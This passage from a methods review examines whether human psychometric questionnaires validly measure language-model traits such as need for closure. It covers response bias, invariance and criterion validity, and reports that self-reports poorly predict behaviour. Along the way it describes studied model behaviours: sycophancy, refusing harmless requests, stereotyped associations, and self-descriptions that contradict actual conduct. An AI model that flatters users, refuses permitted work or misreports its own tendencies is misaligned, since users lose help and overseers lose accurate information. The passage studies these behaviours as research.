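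The pattern held across all ten prompting methods, including one that reversed the order of the answer options, and in both smaller and larger open-weight models. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which models can misread, but leaving out the items with negations hardly changed the personality results. Five models gave the same number to every personality item, like the models with favourite numbers above. Without these five, the correlations between F and R were weaker but still between +0.55 and +0.74.

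Bias was weaker in the proprietary models, at 0.23 on the researchers' average measure, compared with 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the typical proprietary model was no more biased than the typical individual. But an individual's figure includes some noise, and when Meyer and colleagues compared the proprietary models with the average person instead, they found more bias in the models. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but the difference matters for anyone testing leading models, because the headline figures of 81–90% come mostly from smaller open-weight ones.

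Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any of the five traits. So scale alone probably doesn't explain why the proprietary models were less biased.

### Tasks can have the same problem

Response bias can distort a behavioural task if one option label always corresponds to the same tendency. Suppose each question offers two gambles, A and B, and B is always riskier. A model that favours the letter B regardless of content will appear risk-seeking. If the riskier gamble is sometimes labelled A, the same model will choose the riskier gamble on some questions and the safer one on others.

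Meyer and colleagues found the same link between keying and consistency in tasks as in questionnaires, and concluded that replacing questionnaires with tasks does not avoid the problem. Their evidence is thinner for tasks than for questionnaires. The main analysis included only three tasks, all about risk, and in one of them the position of the risky option depended on whether the gambles involved gains or losses. A model that takes more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, as people often do, would look biased on that task even if it chose based on the content of the options.

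A preference for the first or second option could also affect models' answers to scenarios, as a test of cultural values shows. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 225 short scenarios with two reasonable options each, and scored how often a model chose the option at one end of a value scale. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same when the topic, the model's role, the language or the sampling temperature changed. But the options always appeared in the same order, and the scored option came second in 129 of the 141 items where a word-based check could identify it.

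A model that prefers second options would score high in every condition, and that preference would make the ranking look stable. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that this would add a constant to a model's score. They report that a pilot found no substantial order effects, but they no longer have its sample size or effect sizes. They plan to repeat part of the test with the options swapped.

Multiple-choice tests of premature commitment are also open to response bias, as Feng and colleagues found when they changed which letter stood for which diagnosis. Swapping the options is an easy way to check for it. An open conversation, such as the one about the laptop that won't charge, has no option labels, but a model may still tend to ask or to answer whatever the case requires. Pairing each case that calls for a question with one that calls for an answer exposes this tendency, just as reverse-keyed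 items expose a tendency to agree.

### What the bias might be

Meyer and colleagues doubt the obvious explanation, that training makes models agreeable, because a general habit of agreeing would push all models in the same direction, whereas some leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Favouring flattering answers doesn't explain the bias either, because the formulas would count accepting flattering statements and rejecting unflattering ones as part of the trait rather than as response bias.

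Each model's bias was fairly stable in size and direction within one type of instrument, but less stable between questionnaires and tasks. The paper's summary calls the apparent profiles artefacts of the instrument, not properties of the models. That is right about the traits the profiles name, but a stable response bias is itself a property of a model and could be worth studying.

Some answers counted as bias may still depend on the item's content. Under the formulas, anything that moves F and R in the same direction counts as bias. The third model in the table above denies every feeling, so it rejects both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items about feelings. It gets a large negative bias even though its answers are consistent and based on the items' content. Such answers could explain part of the result for personality, where many items mention feelings. They can't explain a preference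 for one label in a choice between gambles, or a model that gives the same number to everything.

Meyer and colleagues list several limits of their study. They treated each model as a single respondent in its default state, always took its most probable answer, and tested only models that had gone through post-training. Their equation leaves out other response biases, such as preferring the middle of the scale or its extremes. They also covered only personality and risk, so it is unknown how much bias affects the closure scale.

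### One component in 45 questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* includes the 41-item version of the closure scale. The researchers gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, one item at a time, on subjects from anxiety to moral values. They calculated each model's score on each questionnaire, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next best, and so on.

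The first component explained 47.1% of the variation, and the second only 12.0%. If the questionnaires measured 45 unrelated things, no component would explain nearly as much as the first did. The closure score correlated with the first component at 0.913 in absolute value (the sign is arbitrary). Scores on mindfulness, empathy and difficulty controlling emotions correlated with that component at least as strongly.

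A closure score that correlates this strongly with mindfulness and empathy scores is unlikely to measure mainly closure. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models. Their closure scores probably differ greatly too, but that wouldn't be evidence that one commits to answers earlier than the other.

However, the figure of 0.913 applies to a weighted score, not the usual closure total. The researchers weighted the 41 items by how models' answers varied together, and the pattern behind these weights captured only 28.3% of the variation in the answers. The remaining variation could still contain information about closure that the score leaves out.

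The researchers think the component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. When they asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models' answers differed much less from one another, especially on some items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave more weight to the items where disagreement fell most correlated with the component at 0.864. This makes sense if some models deny having an inner life when they answer as themselves but don't deny that a typical human has one.

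As a further check, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Models high on the component tended to give higher answers to items about inner life (correlation 0.23) and lower answers to items that would make the respondent look good (−0.39). The second correlation is stronger, so the component reflects more than a tendency to claim experiences.

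Together, the six ratings explained only 22.1% of the differences in how closely items followed the component. Noise accounts for some of the rest, since models gave the same answer only 70.5% of the time when shown an identical item twice. But the item with the strongest positive link to the component was "Once I've made up my mind other people can seldom change my opinion." That item describes freezing and mentions neither a bodily sensation nor an emotion.

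A tendency to agree with items regardless of their content could explain some of the remainder. The researchers report no comparison of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so they can't rule it out. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative links to the component come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, and include "How I dress is important to me." These scales usually run from 1 for "very true" to 4 for "very false". If the researchers kept that order, models high on the component were agreeing with these items as well. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, though, because then the content of the items would make no difference.

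The full closure scale has both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Because the data are also public, researchers could apply Meyer and colleagues' formulas to these answers to find out how much of the difference in closure scores comes from response bias.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the component comes from post-training, in which developers teach models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. The large gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro counts against the idea that developers aim for a particular position on the component.

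### Factors and measurement invariance

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between items and works out how many hidden quantities could have produced them. If pupils' marks in algebra and geometry rise and fall together, and so do their marks in French and German, two factors may be enough to account for all four subjects. For an item that depends on one factor,

answer = intercept + loading × factor + noise

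The intercept is the answer of a respondent at the factor's average, and the loading shows how strongly the answer depends on the factor.

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare how strongly a personality item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things loads on open-mindedness in people and in GPT-4. The loading was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4. The square of a standardised loading is the share of the variation that the factor explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item but only about 6% in GPT-4's.

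One weakness of this comparison is that the human figure comes from 470 different people and the GPT-4 figure from 100 runs of one model. Those runs may all be equally open-minded, leaving the factor little variation to explain. The low loading shows that the item doesn't measure differences between runs of GPT-4, but the item might still measure differences between models. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable.

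Measurement invariance requires that respondents with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever population they belong to. The table shows two ways a closure item could violate this requirement. The figures are invented, and the trait runs from 0 (average) to 1 (clearly above average).

| Population | Expected answer at trait level 0 | Expected answer at trait level 1 |
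|---|---|---|
| People | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Models with a lower intercept | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Models with a lower loading | 3.5 | 3.6 |

If the item has a lower intercept for models, it still ranks them correctly, but comparisons with people are inaccurate because a model that answers 3.5 has a higher need for closure than a person who gives the same answer. If the item has a lower loading for models, it barely separates them. Metric invariance, a weaker form of invariance, requires equal loadings but allows different intercepts. With it, researchers can compare how scores relate to other variables in each population, but they can't compare average scores.

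### Should models take human tests?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI systems and develop tests designed for them. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. Designers fit a psychological test's scoring rules to a particular human population, and those rules may not work elsewhere. The construct that the test measures in humans may not apply to AI systems either.

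They also argue that a match between human and model scores is weak evidence of a shared trait. In one human sample, average scores on the Big Five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that gives the same answer to every item of a balanced questionnaire scores 3, which is within that range. A useful test for a trait should be one that a model without the trait would probably fail.

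One reply is that poor results may show that the instrument is wrong for models, not that models lack stable tendencies. Meyer and colleagues point out that many human items, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body or a will, and they warn against concluding too soon that models have no dispositions. They recommend balanced instruments, and suggest an easier but untested alternative: reversing the answer scale on half the items without rewriting them. Sühr and colleagues would accept a new instrument if its designers validated it on models, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both reject interpreting a model's score on an existing human scale as they would a person's.

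Didenko and colleagues summarise a dispute over strict invariance among researchers who compare values across countries. Welzel and others consider it an excessive requirement, while Meuleman and others reply that ignoring failures of invariance distorts the conclusions. Even the human index behind part of *GYROval* works differently across cultures. Insisting on strict invariance would mean giving up many comparisons between people too.

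That is a fair point about intercepts that differ slightly between countries, but it does less to defend using human questionnaires on models, where the failure is more basic. In people, agreeing with forward-keyed items goes with disagreeing with reverse-keyed ones. In the models that Meyer and colleagues tested, agreeing with one went with agreeing with the other. Relaxing the demand for equal intercepts or loadings would not fix this.

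Some studies do report that human scales work acceptably on models. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 a 13-item questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon, with scales for how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to buy. Alpha was between 0.79 and 0.96 on all three scales for every model except LLaMA-2, and the researchers conclude that the models generally met the usual standards of validity.

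The study did not control for keying. All 13 items are forward-keyed, so a response bias would raise alpha just as a trait would. The procedure could also have made the answers consistent. Each run began with a random question and a random answer from 1 to 7, and the model then answered the remaining questions with its earlier answers in view. A model that merely tried to stay consistent would probably give high answers after a random 6 and low answers after a random 2. Over 500 runs, the items would correlate strongly even if the model had no opinion about Amazon.

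Response bias alone can't explain all of Li and colleagues' results. Answers to items on the same scale were more closely correlated than answers to items on different scales, so the models distinguished usefulness from ease of use. But the items on each scale also have similar wording, and all four about ease of use begin with "It is easy to", so a model could group them correctly because it understands the language.

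The comparison with people was also lenient. In the 248 people surveyed, ease of use predicted the intention to buy much more strongly than usefulness did (0.65 against 0.22), but usefulness was the stronger predictor in all four models. Li and colleagues still count this as agreement because every link was positive and statistically significant.

Meyer and colleagues think researchers should also re-examine earlier reports of valid personality scores in models, including a 2025 report by Serapio-García and colleagues, with keying in mind. A convincing study of a closure scale would use a balanced set of items, ask each one in a new conversation, and report trait and bias separately for each model.

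## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models do

A questionnaire can be free of response bias and still fail to predict behaviour. A model might agree that it weighs several explanations before deciding, disagree with the reverse-keyed version, and then diagnose a patient from the first symptom. Testers have to measure behaviour separately to find out whether it matches the answers.

Criterion validity is how well a test's scores predict an outside measure of the same thing, called the criterion. For a closure questionnaire, a good criterion would be how often each model commits before the sufficiency point.

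### How a noisy criterion hides a real link

Suppose a tester gives each model only ten cases. A model that commits early half the time could easily do so in three cases or in seven, so chance would decide much of the ranking. Even a perfect questionnaire could not predict that part of it. The effect on the correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of criterion)

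Because the true correlation cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation is not expected to exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.97 for the questionnaire and 0.31 for the criterion, this cap is 0.55, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.33. Dividing an observed correlation by the cap estimates the true one.

To estimate a criterion's reliability, researchers can split each model's behaviour ratings into two random halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Scores from half the ratings are noisier than scores from all of them, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. If h is the correlation between halves, the reliability of the full set is 2h / (1 + h), so an h of 0.45 gives a reliability of 0.62.

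The correction deals only with noise. If the criterion reliably measures the wrong behaviour, dividing by the cap won't help.

### Human scales against behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, along with tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. Others measured implicit bias and sycophancy. In the task closest to measuring overconfidence, the model answered factual questions, half of them altered to include invented names or things. It stated its confidence when it answered and again when it reviewed the answer.

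Only about 24% of the links between a trait score and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-235B was the only model whose links matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

Self-reports may still be related to behaviour, since 24% of the associations were significant and only about 5% would be by chance if there were no links. A questionnaire could also predict behaviour through a link opposite to the one found in people. If agreeable models were reliably less sycophantic, for example, their agreeableness scores would still be useful. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, across runs with different prompts and temperatures, so their results show whether a model behaves differently on runs where it describes itself differently, but not whether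 the scores can identify the most sycophantic of 12 models.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models with one another. They gave the models established scales of sexism, racism and morality, and paired each scale with an ordinary request.

| Scale | Request | What counted as the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write a reference letter for a man or a woman | Differences in gender-stereotyped words |
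| Racism | Recommend a neighbourhood to a Black or a white user | Better-off areas for white users |
| Morality | Give advice on a dilemma | Whether the advice upheld a value such as care or fairness |

The scales did fairly well on the usual checks. Answers mostly stayed the same when the wording changed slightly, though much less so when the answer options were reversed, and scores on different scales correlated with one another as expected from theory. But none of the scales predicted behaviour. For sexism and racism, some correlations between scores and behaviour were negative, so models that rejected prejudiced statements more firmly tended to show more bias in their letters or recommendations.

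Noise in the criterion would pull a positive correlation towards zero but would not make it reliably negative. But with only 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the weaker negative results could be chance. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that these scales fail to predict bias than that they predict it in reverse. It also shows that agreement between questionnaires is a poor substitute for testing them against behaviour.

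### Questions written for models

Both studies used scales designed for people, so the failure could come from asking models about traits they don't have. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 were scenarios with four possible replies. The statements describe tendencies ("I tend to") rather than feelings.

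Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 statements led Contreras to keep 100 of them, in five groups:

- responsiveness, or adapting to the user
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness, or caution and refusal
- boldness, or originality and strong opinions
- verbosity, or unrequested extras such as disclaimers and offers of help.

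These five scales were very reliable by the usual standards. Alpha was at least 0.93 on each, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15.

To compare questionnaire scores with behavior, each model replied five times to each of 20 everyday messages, for a total of 2,500 responses. In one message, the user asks when the Roman Empire fell, and in another, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on all five qualities, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged all the responses except those from their own developer's models.

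The table gives correlations across the 25 models. The last column corrects the first for unreliability.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
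| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so there were real differences to predict, but the questionnaire scores mostly didn't predict them. The average correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noisy ratings can't explain this result, because even with that noise, correlations could have reached 0.55 to 0.78, depending on which of the five scales was used.

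Verbosity is a partial exception, because its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the highest possible given its ratings. But self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12). The interval around the 0.40 correlation also includes zero, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models.

The scales' high reliability may partly reflect response bias, because all the items on each scale count in the same direction. A model raises its responsiveness score by disagreeing that it follows instructions exactly as stated, and also by disagreeing that it treats them as a starting point, which is nearly the opposite claim. A model that rejects most statements would therefore get a high score however it behaves. Contreras reports only small gaps between the items written as forward-keyed and those written as reverse-keyed,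 but if those gaps are averaged over models, opposite biases in different models could cancel out. The study is good evidence that asking about model behaviours instead of human traits is not enough to make self-report predictive, but it doesn't show that a questionnaire with items scored in both directions would also fail.

### Boldness and guardedness

Of the five scales, boldness sounds closest to overconfident decisiveness and guardedness sounds closest to its opposite. Their items and ratings measured something else.

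Five of the ten boldness items are about originality, such as choosing unexpected words or taking creative risks. Of the other five, one is about stating things plainly without qualification and another is about adding reminders that individual situations differ, yet agreeing with either raises the score. The four messages meant to bring out boldness asked for the opening of a fairy tale, a child's explanation of the internet, a team name and a Mother's Day card. People then rated whether each response took an original approach rather than a conventional one. A model could be rated original on all four without ever answering a question too early.

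The result for boldness is also imprecise. The interval around the correlation of 0.10 runs from −0.33 to 0.47, and correcting the upper end for unreliability raises it to about 0.67. Self-reported and actual originality could therefore still be substantially linked.

The items closest to commitment ended up on the responsiveness scale, where agreeing with them lowers the score. They describe, for example, presenting a best assessment as definitive, or giving an answer without much qualification when 80% sure of it. But agreeing that one withholds a best guess when unsure also lowers the score, so the total can't distinguish a model that commits too readily from one that holds back too much.

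The failure is clearer for guardedness. People's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five, but self-reports correlated slightly negatively with them, and the upper end of the interval is only about 0.21 after correction. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, at 1.98 standard deviations below the mean, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above the mean.

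However, people may have been rating something other than caution. Six of the 16 items are about refusing or distrusting requests, and the rest cover traits such as keeping an impersonal tone and putting accuracy before agreeableness. The raters judged whether the response "held back from fully engaging with what was asked", which could also describe a short or incomplete answer. The model that people rated most guarded, Amazon's Nova 2 Pro, was also the one they rated least responsive, and models that used more refusal phrases got lower guardedness ratings. Only four of the 20 messages gave a model much reason to be cautious, such as a request for a realistic scene about obtaining a fake driving licence. On those four, the correlation between the ratings and self-report was 0.35, though its interval just includes zero.

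Premature commitment needs its own criterion because a model's willingness to answer requests may not predict whether it commits too early. For example, a model can refuse dangerous requests and still make a diagnosis before asking for missing facts.

### Agreement with model judges

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so someone who used only model judges would have concluded that the scale worked.

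Part of the difference comes from noise, because people rated 300 responses and the judges rated all 2,500. But correcting for unreliability raises the correlation of 0.18 only to 0.26. If all three measures reflected a single quality, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation is lower, which suggests that self-reports and model judges share something that people's ratings lack. With 25 models, the shortfall could still be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it would not have been after correction for testing all five scales.

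Response length and formatting don't seem to explain the correlation between questionnaire scores and judges' ratings. It rose to 0.67 when Contreras held length, formatting and exclamation marks constant. The correlation may arise because models learn similar ideas in training about how a good assistant sounds, then apply them both when describing themselves and when judging others. If so, a model that describes itself as careful could get high ratings for care from another model even if it regularly answers before it has enough evidence. A closure questionnaire would therefore need to be validated against more than model judges' ratings.

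### Where prediction succeeded

Big Five traits predict specific acts weakly in people too. A general question about caution covers driving, spending and card games, so the answer is a poor predictor of behaviour in any one of them. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore also used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's intentions and attitudes towards it. Before the card game, for example, they asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in that game.

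Researchers tested 11 models on four tasks similar to those in *The Personality Illusion*. Each set of questions concerned one of two policies, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain. The models then did the task in either the same conversation or a new one. They received no instruction to act consistently with their answers.

The table gives average correlations between self-report and behaviour within each model. For the confidence task, the self-report is the model's attitude to the policy, and for the other tasks it is the model's intention.

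| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks about as well as intentions predict behaviour in people. They did far better than the Big Five traits, the best of which reached only 0.06 to 0.07.

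But the questionnaire predicted behaviour partly because answering it changed the behaviour. After answering questions about independent judgement, several models almost never gave in to a conflicting opinion, but in a separate conversation they gave in 75–100% of the time. Their self-reports were fairly similar in both settings, so the predictions got worse mainly because the behaviour changed. A closure questionnaire could have the same effect. A model that has just agreed that it should gather evidence before deciding may do so for the rest of the conversation, then go back to answering at once with the next user.

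Across all four tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66), kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The confidence task gives the most encouraging result for this subject, because the link between questionnaire scores and behavior mostly held across conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues treat the result as provisional because a few models account for much of the link. They also could not remove each model's response style by subtracting one set of answers from the other, as they did on other tasks, because the two policies, calibrating confidence and keeping it stable, are not opposites.

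The negative figures for implicit bias mean that models gave more stereotyped associations on runs where they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Testers can still use a stable negative link to predict behaviour, but only if they already know it is negative. Otherwise, they would wrongly expect a stronger stated intention to mean less bias.

All of these correlations come from variation within a model. Suppose model A asks for a missing fact in 20% of cases on runs where it rates its own patience at 3, and in 30% on runs where it rates it at 4. Model B asks in 70% and 80% of cases at the same ratings. Self-report predicts behaviour within each model, but if A rated itself 4 and B rated itself 3, A would look more patient even though it asks in 30% of cases and B asks in 70%. Screening new models requires scores that predict differences between models.

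### A standing disposition or the same instruction

*The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that self-report and behaviour change together. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues told three models how open-minded to be. Each model's prompt also gave it a belief about whether someone had broken a professional rule. The model then read an argument against that belief and reported whether it had changed its mind. In separate runs, the models took a Big Five questionnaire that includes an open-mindedness scale.

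Higher levels of instructed open-mindedness led to more belief change in all three models. Scores on the scale also tended to rise, but less regularly, and two of the models scored highest at level 3 or 4. At the high levels, the scale also ranked Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 in the wrong order, since Phi-4 changed its beliefs more often.

This is evidence that the models followed the instruction. A model told to be open-minded will probably both describe itself as open-minded and give way to arguments, so the two measures can rise together even if neither shows how the model behaves without the instruction. The models also moved more readily in both directions, from the losing side's position to the winning side's and the reverse, so, as with MillStone, changing position more often doesn't show better judgement of arguments. Bilgin and colleagues don't claim that the scale is valid for models or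 that it measures open-mindedness in the ordinary sense.

Instructions can change a model's questionnaire scores without changing its behavior. Han and colleagues found that telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had almost no effect on sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues found that detailed personas made models' self-reports more stable between conversations, but in the nine models whose self-reports hadn't predicted behavior, they still didn't. When scores and behavior agree after an instruction, the model may just be following the instruction, and when they disagree, the instruction may have changed only how the model describes itself.

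A better test would change the tendency without describing it to the model. Dong and colleagues did the first part of this when they trained models to imitate altered copies of themselves, which shifted only how readily the models acted. A tester could train a model this way to answer sooner, then give it a closure questionnaire in a new conversation with no instruction about haste. If its score rose along with its behaviour, the questionnaire would be measuring something about the model itself, whereas an unchanged score would mean the model was repeating a self-description that no longer fitted.

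### What a closure questionnaire would have to show

None of these five studies measured early stopping, because no task let a model choose between deciding and gathering more evidence, with a known point at which the evidence was sufficient. The confidence tasks come closest to measuring overconfidence, and the sycophancy and persuasion tasks show whether a model keeps its answer. Whether a closure score would predict premature commitment is still untested.

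A study testing whether questionnaire scores predict what models do would need to compare models in their ordinary role and give the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations. It should also measure willingness to answer separately from ability, because a high closure score should go with a lower threshold for answering (c) but be only weakly related to sensitivity (d′).

The number of models needed depends heavily on how well the tasks measure the tendency. The table shows roughly how many are needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true correlation is 0.6 and the questionnaire is perfectly reliable.

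| Reliability of the behavioural measure | Expected correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.33 | 68 |
| 0.62 | 0.47 | 33 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 22 |

The first two reliabilities are the lowest and highest for people's ratings in Contreras's study. Testers can raise reliability by giving each model more cases, which is usually easier than finding 40 more models. Models from the same developer tend to be similar, so 25 models may provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would.

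Even if questionnaire scores correlated significantly with early commitment, the questionnaire would be worth using only if it predicted early commitment better than a short behavioural test that costs the same. Psychologists rely on self-report partly because observing people is slow and expensive, but a tester can run a model through hundreds of cases in an afternoon. In Contreras's study, the questionnaires required about 258,000 answers and the behaviour samples only 2,500 responses. Rating those responses took most of the human effort, but a task with a fixed sufficiency point can be scored automatically.

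## Testing the validity of behavioural measures

A behavioural test shows directly what a model did, for example that it picked an option on 81% of exam questions that have no right answer. Testers usually want to conclude something wider, such as that the model tends to commit too early, or does so more than another model. That conclusion needs as much support as one drawn from a model's description of itself in a questionnaire.

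Behavioural tests sometimes measure the wrong thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One benchmark, BBQ-accuracy, was designed to measure social bias, but its ranking of the models was closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A good score may therefore mostly reflect good reasoning.

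*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) argues that the evidence required depends on the claim. Researchers who use a model to label texts mainly have to show that the labels are accurate. To claim that a model has a lasting tendency, they also have to show that the results repeat, that equivalent versions of the test agree, and that the scores relate to other measures as expected.

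### Convergent and discriminant validity

A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same tendency. It has discriminant validity if its results don't agree too closely with those of tests of something else. A score for premature commitment should not simply measure ability, verbosity or general caution.

In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and correlating all the scores, to check both that measures of the same trait agree and that measures of different traits are distinct. Suppose testers measure premature commitment and overconfident decisiveness, each with exam questions and with conversations. The two scores for premature commitment should correlate strongly even though the methods differ. If the two exam scores correlate more strongly than the two premature commitment scores do, the exam format probably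 accounts for much of both exam scores.

Existing benchmarks don't form such a neat grid, so Desai and colleagues grouped them by the concept each was meant to measure and compared correlations within and between groups. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. Sometimes a shared format produced more agreement than a shared concept. *BenchBrowser* (2026) also reports that test questions on the same topic can rank models differently, sometimes in reverse.

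Weak agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is faulty. They may define the concept differently, with good reasons for both definitions, and there is rarely a validated test to compare them with.

Desai and colleagues also compared individual answers, using a statistical model in which each language model has a trait level and each question has a difficulty. They held out 20% of the results on two benchmarks and predicted them both with one trait level per model and with a separate level for each benchmark. If separate levels predict no better, one trait is enough to describe results on both benchmarks. Testers could apply this method to two sets of unanswerable questions.

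### Five models ranked four ways

Handler and colleagues found high rates of premature answers in every format they tried, and concluded that models have a broader tendency to answer when they should stop. High rates show that the fault is common, but a tester can use one format to predict which models will do badly in another only if the models rank similarly in both.

The table ranks the five models by their baseline rates, from the lowest (1) to the highest (5).

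| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA | HealthBench | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With n models and a difference of d between a model's two ranks,

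ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For MedQA and the adversarial queries, the differences in rank are −2, 0, −1, −1 and 4. Their squares add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 22) / (5 × 24) = −0.1. The correlation is 1.0 between the two multiple-choice sets, 0.2 between MedQA and HealthBench, and 0.5 between HealthBench and the adversarial queries.

The two multiple-choice sets share a prompt and a scoring rule, and they agree perfectly. Agreement is much weaker when the format changes, as would happen if the format drove the scores. But the adversarial queries also differ in content, since many test whether a model resists an unsafe instruction.

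Five models are too few to establish a common tendency or rule one out. With so few, only a perfect correlation reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and leaving out Claude Opus 4.7 raises the correlation from −0.1 to 0.8.

### Ability, length and caution

Two tests of premature commitment could agree strongly just because more capable models do better on both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis, shows a similar problem with benchmarks, where the dominant common factor in the scores is often a proxy for model size.

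Testers can check this with a partial correlation, which estimates how far two scores agree among models of equal ability. If r is the correlation between the tests, and a and b are their correlations with ability,

partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two tests of premature commitment correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with accuracy on questions that include all the necessary facts. Controlling for that accuracy leaves a partial correlation of (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.2, so most of the agreement between the tests came from ability. The control should measure knowledge of the subject, not skill at noticing that something is missing, because that skill is part of what the tests measure and removing it would also remove some of the tendency to commit prematurely.

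Reply length matters mostly in free-text tests, where a longer reply has more room for a caveat or a question. A model that ends every reply with "Do you have any other symptoms?" could pass without identifying which information was missing. Stricter scoring would credit only questions whose answers could change the advice.

General caution is harder to rule out. Presacan and colleagues ran four models five times on complete psychiatric notes. Ranking the models by unsupported diagnoses gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by needless abstentions (rank correlation −1.0). A test that recorded only unsupported diagnoses would therefore have measured little more than how often each model abstained.

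Pairing cases that have sufficient evidence with cases that don't, as in the signal detection analysis, separates a low threshold for answering (c) from poor judgement of the evidence (d′). It doesn't show whether the low threshold is specific to decisions about evidence. To find out, testers could also measure how often each model refuses harmless requests that contain all the necessary information.

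### Agreement on when the evidence is enough

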